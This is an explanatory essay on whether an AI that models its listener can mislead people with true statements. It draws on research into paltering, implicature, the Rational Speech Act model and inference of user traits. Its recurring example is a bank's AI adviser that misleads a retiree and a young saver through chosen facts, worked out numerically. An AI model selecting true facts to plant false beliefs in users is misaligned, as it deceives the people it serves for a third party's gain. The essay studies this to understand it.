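# Does knowing the listener help an AI mislead with true statements?

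## How can true statements mislead, and what does the listener have to do with it?

Paltering is the use of true statements to give someone a false impression. Negotiators, advertisers and politicians do it. People now ask chatbots for advice about money and health, so whether AI systems do it too is a practical question. A system that can predict what a particular listener will infer may also be able to choose true facts that will mislead them.

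Suppose a bank runs an AI adviser and wants customers to buy a certain investment fund. The fund returned 8.2% a year over the last three years. It paid out income in 11 of the last 12 quarters, and it holds 140 securities across nine sectors. Its worst one-year fall in the past decade was 18%. It charges 1.45% a year, though there is a cheaper version for customers who stay in for at least two years. (These facts come from *JANUS*, by Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), a test of how language models, the systems behind chatbots, present evidence. The customers are fictional.)

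Margaret is 60, retires next year and will live on this money, so an 18% fall just as she starts drawing on it would hurt her badly. The adviser dwells on the quarterly payments and adds that the fund is spread across 140 securities. She concludes that her capital is safe. Daniel, who is 33, needs his savings in eighteen months to buy a flat, and he hates fees. The adviser tells him about the 8.2% return and mentions that a cheaper version exists. He concludes that he will pay the lower fee, but he won't, because he will have to sell before the two years are up. Both customers now wrongly believe the fund suits them, although everything the adviser told them was true.

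*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the current definition of paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, as distinct from stating a falsehood or staying silent while someone else is mistaken. In one of its negotiation experiments, 80 students played landowners dealing with a buyer who secretly planned a commercial development. The buyer answered some sellers' questions about his plans by stressing that his firm had only ever built homes. Afterwards, 8% of these sellers believed the truth, compared with 92% of those who got an honest answer and 3% of those who got a lie. One author, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors state that she did not collect any for this experiment, and the fourth did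 not know.

A definition made for negotiators assumes an intent to deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which classifies the kinds of bullshit language models write, keeps that assumption and describes paltering as true statements "intended to mislead." Whether a language model intends anything is a hard question, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *From Hallucination to Scheming* by counting an output as deceptive if it systematically creates or sustains false beliefs in the people who receive it, whatever process produced it. They call the true but misleading kind "pragmatic distortion." The effect is what matters for Margaret, and it is also the part an experiment can measure.

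### Where the false step comes from

The customers infer the false beliefs from what the adviser says, though the adviser never states them. Linguists and philosophers call what a listener takes a statement to suggest beyond its literal meaning an implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry lists "misleading without lying" among its ordinary uses. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she replies that she has to work, he will take that as a no. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled him without lying.

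The philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the term "implicature" in 1975, argued that implicatures arise because listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which means saying what is relevant and saying enough of it. Daniel has just explained that he needs his money in eighteen months, so when the adviser answers that there is a cheaper version, he assumes he can have it, because otherwise the adviser would have no reason to mention it. Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding to what they said, without retracting any of it. If the adviser had said, "There is a cheaper version, but you would have to stay in for two years," Daniel would not have formed the false belief.

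Margaret's mistake has a different origin. She already thinks that a fund which pays out regularly can't lose much, and she interprets the adviser's fact in light of that belief. A strict follower of Grice might hesitate to call this an implicature, since her mistake depends so little on the conversation itself. The broad sense of the word covers both customers, though, because each reaches a false belief in a similar way, by combining a true sentence with something they bring to it.

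A speaker who cannot lie can still choose which facts to give, in what order, and with what emphasis. Fund companies openly choose which facts to advertise. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile, and that investors, including professionals, responded to the figures as though nobody had selected them. Order matters because people judge an argument's importance partly by its position. Giannouris and colleagues illustrate emphasis with a health insurance scenario in which the plan's members could pay up to $8,900 a year out of pocket. A model with the goal of raising enrollment gave the correct figure but wrote "just $8,900."

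### One sentence, two listeners

"The fund paid out income in 11 of the last 12 quarters" misleads Margaret, but a retired accountant who knows that a fund can keep paying while its price drops would take it only as a useful fact about income. These two listeners differ in what they believe. Listeners can also differ in their circumstances, as with the cheaper version of the fund. Daniel and a customer who plans to hold the fund for ten years both conclude that they will pay the lower fee, but only the ten-year customer is right.

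If the messages were swapped, Margaret would hear about the cheaper version and Daniel about quarterly income, and probably neither would buy. This is the intuition behind the claim that knowing the listener helps an AI mislead, and we can quantify it with some assumptions about how each customer reasons.

However, some wrong inferences are so common that a speaker can mislead people without knowing anything about them. American fund advertisements must carry the notice that past performance does not guarantee future results. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, showed 167 people advertisements for two funds with equal average returns, one rising steadily and one with no pattern. The longer the rising run, the more people preferred that fund, and the notice made no difference. When asked what the notice meant, they agreed most strongly that past performance is a helpful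 but uncertain guide (7.0 on a nine-point scale). The statement that it is completely irrelevant, which is closer to the mainstream view in finance, scored 4.3. "Does not guarantee" seems to carry the implicature "but it helps." In a follow-up with 120 people, a blunter notice that called past performance irrelevant reduced their willingness to buy.

The relevant result for Margaret and Daniel is that people's knowledge of funds and experience with them did not predict their preferences in the first of these experiments. When an error is that widespread, a generic message, the same for everyone, is enough to mislead people. Information about the individual can only help where individuals would draw different conclusions. They sometimes do. Koehler and Mercer found that differences in statistical reasoning affected who fell for selected figures. How often this happens has to be measured, and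 it probably varies a lot by topic.

### What a speaker can know about a listener

A listener model is a speaker's estimate of what a listener believes, wants and will conclude from a message. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Their listener has initial beliefs about a set of facts, a rule for updating those beliefs after each statement, and a reward function that encodes what the listener wants and so determines what they will do. For most purposes, a chatbot counts as having a listener model even without this formal structure, as long as it varies its choice of facts between listeners the way a good estimate of each listener would suggest.

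The estimate can draw on a profile, meaning recorded facts about the listener such as age, politics, personality scores or past conversations. The bank, for example, has Margaret's date of birth and her balance. The estimate can also draw on what the listener says. No file mentions Daniel's flat, but he typed it into the chat. Finally, the estimate can include a guess about how the listener reasons. Margaret never stated her belief that regular payments mean safety, and no record contains it, so the adviser would have to infer it from how people in general, or people like her, think.

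Having records about a listener is different from being able to predict what the listener will infer. An adviser with no stored records would still have whatever the customer types. Even a detailed profile is useless to a speaker who can't infer "will take regular payments as a sign of safety" from "aged 60." An experiment that gives a chatbot someone's profile therefore tests whether the records help, which is a narrower question than whether accurate prediction would help.

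People can tailor true statements to what a listener expects, but they may not do so when they have to infer those expectations. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) had participants play a pirate who must give a treasure hunter a true hint about which of four maps is genuine. One available hint seemed to point to a wrong map, and another gave no useful information. Participants chose the misleading hint far more often when told that the hunter expected a hint from a teammate than when told that the hunter expected one from an opponent. In an earlier version, participants had to infer the hunter's suspicion from the number of deceivers in the pirate crew, and their choices did not change with it. The researchers suspect that tracking suspicion takes too much mental effort unless someone points it out. The experiment measured only which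 hints participants chose; because the hunter was imaginary, it could not show whether those hints would mislead a real listener.

Personalization means changing a message to suit one listener, using a profile or what the listener has said. It is not wrong in itself. An honest adviser who knew Margaret's plans would open with the 18% fall, because she most needs that fact and is least likely to ask about it. The same adviser would tell Daniel about the two-year rule before he got his hopes up. The adviser would leave both customers with more accurate beliefs than a standard leaflet would, using the same listener model that could have been used to mislead them.

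### Persuading someone and misleading them

Personalization can move beliefs toward the truth or away from it, so it matters what a study measures. Persuasive effect is the average change in opinion or belief that a message causes. Belief accuracy is how close the resulting belief is to the truth. Suppose customers rate from 0 to 100 how well the fund suits them, and Margaret and the ten-year saver both go from 40 to 70. The persuasive effect is 30 points for each. If the right answer is 10 for Margaret and 80 for the saver, her error has doubled from 30 points to 60, while his has shrunk from 40 to 10. A study that measured only persuasive effect would score the two conversations the same.

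An existing measure of deception averages how far a listener's beliefs shift after each statement, but doesn't account for whether they shift toward the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues replaced it with belief misalignment, which measures the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. It matched human judgments of deception better than the four older measures they tried. The listeners in these dialogues were themselves language models, so the result supports the measure but is not evidence of how easily people are misled.

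Readers who have all the facts can tell persuading apart from misleading. Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators 50 pairs of summaries. The same model wrote both summaries in a pair from the same evidence, once with an institutional goal and once without. The annotators judged which summary would make a reasonable person more likely to do what the institution wanted and, separately, which gave a rosier impression than the evidence warranted. Among the pairs that the benchmark scored as least distorted, they picked the goal-driven summary as more persuasive half the time, but as more misleading only 14% of the time. Among the most distorted pairs, the figures were 80% and 56%. The annotators were judging texts with the complete evidence in front of them, which Margaret doesn't have.

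True but misleading statements are hard to spot without considering the listener, which partly explains why evidence about them is scarce. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 tests of deception in language models and found that all of them covered fabrication, but only three touched on true but misleading statements and none focused on them. They note that testing for such statements requires judging what recipients would infer. *JANUS* came out two months later and fills some of the gap, though it never varies the listener while holding the facts fixed.

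Pure paltering may also be rare among speakers who are free to lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), humans and language models tried to talk people into particular answers, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones. The claim about listener knowledge therefore matters most under a truth constraint, an instruction or rule to make only accurate statements. A bank with a compliance department, for example, has good reason to impose one.

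### The claim in four links

The claim that knowing the listener helps an AI mislead with true statements is a chain, and it needs all of these to hold:

1. The system can predict what a particular listener will infer from a true statement.
2. That prediction improves its choice of true facts, including their order and emphasis, beyond what a generic message would achieve.
3. People end up with less accurate beliefs as a result.
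4. The effect survives in ordinary use by many people, who ask their own questions and can look things up elsewhere.

Any of them could fail while the others hold. The adviser might predict Margaret perfectly and gain nothing, because the line about quarterly payments would have fooled most people her age anyway. It might find exactly the facts that make Daniel want to buy, yet not mislead him, because he has read the fee table and accepted the higher charge. Or it might all work in a laboratory, where a participant has ten minutes and one source, but have little effect on a customer who shows the conversation to her daughter before signing. Whether an AI system would want to mislead anyone is a separate question, and in this case the motive comes from the bank.

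## Why would a better picture of the listener help a speaker who cannot lie?

A speaker who knows how each listener will react can choose the true message most likely to mislead each one. On average, this misleads at least as many people as sending everyone the single most misleading true message. This can be proved mathematically, without an experiment. The number of additional people misled depends on the case and can be zero.

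### The gain from tailoring

Let m be the message the speaker picks from a set of true messages that differ in their facts, order and emphasis. Let t be the listener's type, meaning everything about the listener that affects what they will conclude, such as Margaret's belief that regular payments mean safety or Daniel's plan to sell in eighteen months. Then u(m,t) is the chance that a listener of type t forms the false belief after hearing m. For the bank's customers, the false belief is that the fund suits them.

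Write E for the average over all listeners, with common types counting for more than rare ones, and "max" for the highest value the speaker can reach by its choice of message. A speaker who has to use a generic message works out the average of u for each message and sends the one with the highest average, which gives max E[u(m,t)]. A speaker who knows everyone's type sends each type whatever works best on it, and the average of those results is E[max u(m,t)]. The gain from tailoring is the difference:

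gain = E[max u(m,t)] − max E[u(m,t)]

Tailoring a message to the listener's type never lowers the speaker's average result. The speaker can always send the best generic message, and departs from it only if another message works better on that type, so the result is at least as high for every type. Tailoring gains nothing when the same message is best for every type.

Suppose the bank has two equally common types of customer, A and B, and the adviser has room for one fact. It can mention the fund's past returns, or it can mention that there is no fee for joining, which is true even though the annual charge remains. These are the chances that each fact misleads each type:

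| True fact | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past returns | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No joining fee | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Sending either fact to everyone misleads half the customers. If the adviser knows each customer's type, it can tell A customers about the joining fee and B customers about past returns. This misleads 60% of the A customers and 70% of the B customers, or 65% overall, which is 15 percentage points more than sending everyone the same fact.

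If B's reaction to the no-fee fact rises from 0.40 to 0.65, sending that fact to everyone misleads 62.5% of customers. Tailoring still misleads 65%, because B still hears about past returns, so the gain from tailoring shrinks to 2.5 points. The adviser knows its customers as well as before, but that knowledge now helps very little because one fact works well on almost everybody.

A real adviser would have to guess the type from a profile. If it always acts on its guess, and the guess is right with probability q for both types, it misleads customers at a rate of 0.65q + 0.35(1 − q) under the original numbers. The 0.35 is the average for wrong guesses, which send past returns to A (0.30) and the no-fee fact to B (0.40). The overall rate exceeds the generic message's 0.50 whenever q is above 50%. After the change, wrong guesses mislead 47.5% on average and the generic message misleads 62.5%,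 so the adviser needs a q of more than about 86% to mislead more customers than the generic message does. With a profile that is right 70% of the time, it would mislead 56% of customers under the original numbers, six points more than with a generic message. After the change, it would mislead just under 60%, almost three points fewer than with a generic message.

The adviser's guesses must be this accurate because a wrong guess loses much more than a right one gains. Switching a customer from the no-fee fact to past returns gains 0.05 if the customer is a B but loses 0.30 if the customer is an A. To gain on average, the adviser must be right more than six times for each time it is wrong, or about 86% of the time. An adviser that knew how reliable its guesses were would ignore a profile less accurate than this, while an overconfident one would use it and do worse.

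The gain therefore depends on how much people differ in which facts work best on them, and on how accurately the profile identifies each person's type. If B were simply more gullible than A, so that every fact worked better on B by the same amount, the gain would be zero, because the same fact would be best for both. The adviser also has to know the numbers in the table. If it has only rough estimates, the fact with the highest estimate for each type tends to be one whose effect is overestimated. With many possible messages and little data on each type, tailoring can then do worse than a generic message chosen using averages across all types, which rest on more data.

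The same inequality holds if u is the chance that a customer forms a true belief, or the chance that the customer buys. But the values in the table could be quite different in each case, so we can't infer how much personalization helps a speaker mislead people from a measured gain in persuasion.

A ban on lying can make a listener model more valuable. Suppose the adviser could also tell the lie that the fund cannot lose money, and 80% of both types would believe it. The lie would mislead more people of each type than either true fact, so the adviser would have no use for a profile. If the bank forbids the lie, the adviser misleads at most 65% of people, but knowing each person's type accounts for 15 percentage points of that. A ban could also make a listener model less valuable, if different lies worked on different people but one true fact misled them all.

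### How listeners get from words to beliefs

The customers' reactions in the table were assumed. To predict them, a speaker needs an account of how listeners draw conclusions from what they hear. The Rational Speech Act model is a mathematical version of Grice's idea that listeners interpret a sentence partly by asking why the speaker chose it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model as three layers of reasoning.

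At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who accepts that the message is true and infers nothing else. If s is a possible state of the world and P(s) is how likely the listener thought it beforehand, then

L₀(s | m) ∝ P(s) × [1 if m is true in s, otherwise 0]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener crosses out the states in which the message would be false and rescales the rest to add up to one. Above this listener is a speaker, S₁, who knows the true state and prefers messages that would lead the literal listener to it:

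S₁(m | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(s | m) − C(m)])

C(m) is the effort of saying m, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best option. When α is zero the speaker chooses at random, and when it is very large the speaker always takes the best message. At the top, the pragmatic listener, L₁, works backwards from the message to the states in which such a speaker would have been likely to send it:

L₁(s | m) ∝ P(s) × S₁(m | s)

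Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one object and may use one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 50%. A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which fits only one object. With α set to 1 and equal effort for every word, that speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits only that object, and says "blue" or "square" half the time each. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares one half with one third and gives the blue square a probability of 60%. The extra ten percentage points are an implicature, because the literal meaning of "blue" doesn't favour squares.

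Listeners with different expectations reach different conclusions from the same word. If a listener thought beforehand that the speaker was twice as likely to mean the circle as the blue square, the same calculation gives the circle a 57% probability. If the speaker meant the square, "blue" would help a listener with no expectations but mislead this one.

Daniel's mistake about the fund works the same way. "There is a cheaper version" is literally true whether or not he qualifies for it. Suppose he thinks he has a 50% chance of qualifying, and that a helpful adviser would mention the cheaper version 80% of the time if he qualified and 10% of the time if he did not. When the adviser mentions it, Daniel's confidence that he qualifies rises to 89%.

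A speaker can use listeners' reasoning without reproducing it, as long as it correctly predicts what they will conclude. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 language models sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd. But when they were asked in which situations a speaker could have said one, their answers did not match what they would say as speakers in those situations. Their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about a famous paradox. The study tested judgments about sentences and did not involve persuading or misleading anyone.

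### From informing to persuading

The speaker in the standard model wants the listener to know the truth. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) calls this assumption of cooperation the framework's most limiting idealisation, and adds speakers who may be honest or deceptive. Changing the speaker's aim is enough to turn the model into an account of paltering. Scontras and colleagues show that the standard speaker's choice is a product of three factors: whether the message is true, how much it tells the listener, and how little effort it takes. A palterer still says only true things, but chooses them to serve an aim of its own instead of to tell the listener as much as possible.

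Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the combined aim as

U = ln L₀(s | m) + β × ln L₀(s* | m)

Here s is the true state, and s* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in, which may be false. β is how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. When β is zero, the formula reduces to the one for an ordinary informative speaker.

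The Stick Contest is a game that tests this idea. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", the other if the judge decides "shorter". Contestants cannot lie, because they can only show one of the actual sticks. Every stick also gives the judge the same amount of information, the length of one of the five, so the informative part of the formula is the same for all of them and drops out. The speaker therefore chooses among true messages purely by how well they persuade.

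Suppose the sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They average six, so "longer" is correct. The contestant who wants "shorter" shows the judge the two-inch stick. If the judge thinks every whole-inch length is equally likely and doesn't consider why the contestant chose that stick, she expects the other four to average five inches. Her estimate for all five then falls to 4.4 inches, so she leans toward the wrong answer.

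A stick is evidence even to a literal listener. Daniel's case needs one more layer of reasoning, because a literal listener learns nothing about his eligibility from "there is a cheaper version." The adviser has to treat Daniel as a pragmatic listener and choose its words by predicting what he will think a helpful adviser meant by them. Ransom and colleagues sketch a model of this kind for their pirate game, in which sender and receiver each reason about the other. They keep the standard speaker's rule, in which a positive α favours messages that raise the receiver's belief in the truth, but also allow a negative α, which favours messages that lower it. Their pirate needs only to steer the treasure hunter away from the right map, whereas the bank's adviser has to lead Daniel to a particular false belief.

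### When a good point backfires

A true fact that supports a conclusion can make people believe the conclusion less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. A juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence may come to think the defendant more likely to be innocent. Similarly, a reference that praises only a candidate's very good handwriting hurts the candidate's chances. The listener reasons that a speaker with better evidence would have used it. That inference requires a speaker who favours one side and knows what better evidence there would be.

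The stick example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows one stick. The table gives the judge's estimate of the average length of all five sticks, first if she takes the stick at face value and then if she assumes the contestant picked the longest. In both cases she starts by assuming every whole-inch length is equally likely.

| Stick shown | Estimate at face value | Estimate if it is the longest |
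|---|---|---|
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 7 inches | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 3.8 |

A nine-inch stick keeps most of its effect on a suspicious judge. A six-inch stick is longer than the five-inch midpoint, but she correctly infers that none of the other sticks is longer than six inches, so her estimate drops far below five. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) similarly shows that weak evidence from research can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief when the only distortion is selective reporting.

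Barnett and colleagues ran the contest with 723 people. Each participant first said which stick a contestant would be most likely to show, then judged by moving a slider between "shorter" and "longer" after seeing a stick. About two thirds (485) expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only one inch past the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence had backfired. Among the other 238, who did not expect this, the average was 50.1, so the weak stick neither helped nor hurt the contestant's case.

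This experiment measured how far beliefs moved, but not how accurate they ended up. Because participants brought their own expectations to the game, the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as attentiveness, although the researchers screened for inattention. A model that combined literal and pragmatic listeners fitted the answers best. A simpler model, in which people count evidence against a claim if the evidence falls below some minimum standard, whoever presents it, fitted almost as well. But it doesn't explain why people's expectations of the contestants should be related to their reactions as judges.

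### Listeners who discount

A listener who knows that the speaker is selecting facts can give them less weight. If Daniel remembers that the bank wants to sell him the fund, he will expect the adviser to mention the cheaper version whether or not he qualifies. If he puts the chance of this at 80% if he qualifies and 70% if he does not, hearing about the cheaper version raises his confidence that he qualifies from 50% to only 53%, instead of 89%. So the speaker's advantage depends on predicting how much this particular listener will discount what he hears. The same true fact can also move two listeners' estimates in opposite directions. When a contestant who wants "shorter" shows a four-inch stick, a trusting judge's estimate falls to 4.8 inches, but a judge who assumes that it is the shortest of the five raises hers to 6.2.

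A speaker who correctly predicts the listener's suspicion can still mislead. It can hold back its strongest argument to look neutral, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that some participants who expected weaker sticks were thinking of this tactic. It can also tell the truth and count on the listener to disbelieve it. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, in *Who's the deceiver?*, study games in which players can tell the truth to deceive.

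*Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) notes that when everyone knows a speaker is uncooperative, a fully rational listener will see through any misleading implicature, so a fully rational speaker will not attempt one. Misleading implicatures can still work if people follow each other's reasoning for only a few steps. In models of this sort, a level-0 listener takes every statement at face value, a level-1 speaker exploits that listener, a level-2 listener expects the exploitation, and so on. A speaker does best by staying exactly one step ahead of the listener, because a speaker who is two steps ahead guards against suspicions that the listener does not have.

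The formal listener that Abdulhai and colleagues use in their work on deceptive dialogue is at the bottom of this ladder. It treats whatever the speaker states as very probably true and does not account for why the speaker left something out. This makes it the easiest kind of listener to mislead, so results from such listeners may not apply to warier people.

### Do people fit their deception to the audience?

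People adjust their lies to what they think a listener believes. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, had students play a game with red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red, truthfully or not. The receiver accepts the report or calls it a lie. In the basic version, senders earn a point for every red marble in an accepted report and lose five points if the receiver catches them lying, so they do best with the biggest lie that the receiver will believe. Participants alternated between the two roles, playing against a computer.

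In an experiment with 212 students, both players could see what share of the marbles in the box was red. When senders had drawn five red marbles but reported a different number, their reports averaged 4.8 if the box was 20% red, 5.5 if it was 50% red and 6.3 if it was 80% red. (The averages count every false report, including mistakes.) Receivers accepted high numbers more readily when the box held more red marbles. But senders could have chosen their false numbers using only their own sense of what was plausible.

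A follow-up with 258 students separated what the sender believed from what the receiver believed. The receiver saw the box through a small window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what was in the window. The window could show 80% red when the whole box was 20% red. Senders' lies depended more on what the receiver saw, which explained about 12% of the variation in the lies, than on what the sender knew about the whole box, which explained about 0.3%. An earlier account of this follow-up, *Lies are crafted to the audience* (Oey and Vul, 2021), found that 40% of all reports were false. Participants also lied more often when the window made large numbers look plausible, so they chose when to lie as well as what to say.

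When senders were asked what the receiver believed about the box, their answers leaned toward what they could see and the receiver could not. Judging a listener's beliefs is harder outside the laboratory, because nobody shows a liar the listener's evidence. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, point out that we rarely know everything the other person knows, and propose that people who want to be believed consider what private information the listener might have.

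All of these marble experiments concern lies. They measured what senders chose to say to a computer opponent, so they do not show how many people a well-fitted lie would persuade or mislead. A liar needs a model of the listener to predict what the listener will fail to catch, while a palterer, who has nothing false to hide, needs one to predict what the listener will infer. Both have to represent a belief they do not share, which is the ability the window tested.

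There is some evidence that theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want, causes deception and does not merely accompany it. Ding and colleagues (2015), cited by Oey and colleagues, taught it to young children who had been honest, and the training led them to lie. This study too is about lies, and it addresses the more basic question of whether children deceive at all, rather than whether a better picture of one listener makes an adult's deception more effective.

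True statements are closer to the adviser's situation, and many people prefer them to lies when they have something to hide. Before their pirate game, Ransom and colleagues asked 96 students to imagine situations that gave them a reason to deceive. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. One possible answer was "I won $2000 playing Poker", which is true but leaves out the losses. Across all the situations, 37% of the students' answers were the full truth, 37% were misleading truths, 15% were uninformative remarks and 10% were lies.

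The pirate game showed that misleading someone with true facts can give away part of the truth. Some of the misleading hints ruled out none of the four maps, while others ruled out one or two, which helped the treasure hunter narrow the search. In both versions of the game, with 120 and 76 participants, people chose the misleading hint less often the more maps it ruled out, and chose an uninformative hint instead. The uninformative hint was the most popular choice overall. A bank's adviser faces the same trade-off when a flattering fact would prompt an awkward question, but it will not sell many funds if it tells customers nothing useful.

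Franke and colleagues studied verbal implicatures. Someone who has finished your new shampoo can truthfully say "I used some of your new shampoo", because using all of it includes using some, but you will probably conclude that there is some left. Participants in their signaling game sent messages to a cooperative partner, a strategic opponent, or a non-strategic opponent. They could exploit three kinds of implicature: the "not all" that people hear in "some", the "exactly three" in "three", and implicatures that arise only in a particular context. For example, if you have bought presents for both Laurel and Hardy, you can mention only the one for Laurel to suggest that you bought none for Hardy.

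When participants could tell how an opponent interpreted messages, they used all three kinds to exploit that. The researchers conclude that speakers expect listeners to draw implicatures even from someone they know is uncooperative. The game allowed outright lies as well as misleading truths. It measured only what speakers chose, so it shows that people will tailor an implicature to an opponent, but not how often a human listener would be misled by it.

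Number words make it less clear what counts as a false statement. Participants relied on "three" to mean "exactly three" as firmly as they relied on literal content, whoever they were playing against. Franke and colleagues also cite research in which people rated misleading statements on a scale from "definitely not a lie" to "definitely a lie", and clearly counted misleading numbers as lies but placed misleading uses of "some" in the middle. A rule against false statements might therefore stop an adviser from saying that a fund has three fees when it has four, yet allow it to say that some customers lost money when all of them did.

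Listeners may be less watchful with implicatures than with assertions. Franke and colleagues draw two reasons from earlier work. People are more vigilant about claims to which a speaker is strongly committed, and less vigilant about conclusions they have reached themselves. The speaker can also deny having meant the implicature. These advantages may explain why deceivers sometimes stick to the truth even when no rule requires it. In a game by Montague and colleagues (2011), described in the same paper, receivers could check whether a hint was false, and players preferred misleading hints to false ones.

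Most of these experiments examine only the speaker's choice. In *Where the truth lies*, Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019) also studied receivers, in two related experiments that again ruled out lying. Some people inferred the other player's intentions from the context and the message. They were more likely to mislead as senders and easier to mislead as receivers. Others were defensive and took the same cautious approach in every situation. The receivers were trying to find the truth, and true information led some of them away from it, so this is evidence about misleading and not only about persuasion. It also suggests that people differ in how much they discount what they are told, which a speaker would have to predict for each listener.

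## How well can AI systems predict what a particular person believes and will conclude?

In the example of the bank's two types of customer, the adviser knew how likely each fact was to mislead each type, but a real system would have to estimate that. It could try to infer Margaret's traits, such as her age and her caution about money, or her current beliefs, such as the belief that regular payments mean safety. It could also try to predict what she will conclude from a particular sentence. Misleading her depends on predicting her conclusion, but most tests measure how well AI systems infer traits and beliefs, which are easier to check.

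### Traits

It is easy to guess the age of a customer who asks what will happen to her savings "when I stop work next summer". Staab and colleagues (2024) tested language models on posts by 520 Reddit users, for each of whom human annotators had recorded eight personal attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), which extends this work to speech, they showed that models can infer personal information from text without having memorised it in training. The profiles were too sensitive to release, so other researchers built SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 comments that AI systems wrote in the voices of invented people.

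*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines small clues from many ordinary posts and records which post each clue came from. The system correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes in SynthPAI and 84.6% in PANDORA, a collection of comments by real Reddit users. Strong methods that use only the text scored within two points of it on SynthPAI, so this kind of guessing does not require special software.

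Personality seems harder to infer than age or occupation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models that had read a person's writing could fill in a personality questionnaire as that person would. The average error was low, but in many set-ups the answers stayed close to what the model would give for anybody. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only on some traits. Guessing the average for everyone produces small errors because most people are near the average, but it gives a speaker no basis for tailoring a message to a particular person.

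### What a system holds about its user

Chat models form estimates of their users even when nobody asks them to. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers called probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They built a dashboard that shows users these estimates, and found that altering an estimate inside the model changed its answers.

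*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined the internal state that some models carry forward as they read. From that state alone, an outsider could estimate the ages of 300 invented authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The state therefore contains information about an author's age, but the experiment did not test whether that information affects the model's answers.

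*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites evidence that models answer less accurately when the user seems less knowledgeable. It also warns that a system might include or omit facts to suit what it infers about a user's state of mind, and that the user would struggle to notice. But a model can adapt to a user without predicting what that user will infer. It might give Margaret simpler explanations because it takes her for a retiree, without estimating what she will conclude about her capital.

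Assistants can also carry information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can save facts about a user, draw on past chats and, with permission, read connected accounts such as email and calendars. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from saved notes to past conversations in April 2025. If Daniel's assistant had this kind of memory, he would need to mention his flat only once, perhaps months before he asked about the fund.

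### Beliefs in a quiz

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with the false-belief task. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave the room. Someone else then moves the object, and the child must say where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must separate what the character believes from what is true. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recount how GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-olds do, and how critics showed that small changes to the tasks could make earlier models fail. In one version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same kind of answer when she could see the popcorn through a transparent bag.

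Newer models are much harder to confuse. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on the standard task, or on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers also wrote 14 new tasks with the kinds of changes that had made earlier models fail. Claude passed ten when allowed to reason before answering. In one of the four it failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But a flower on top of a suitcase is presumably in plain view, so Adu would see it when he walked in. The researchers suspect that such tasks are easy only for someone who can picture the scene.

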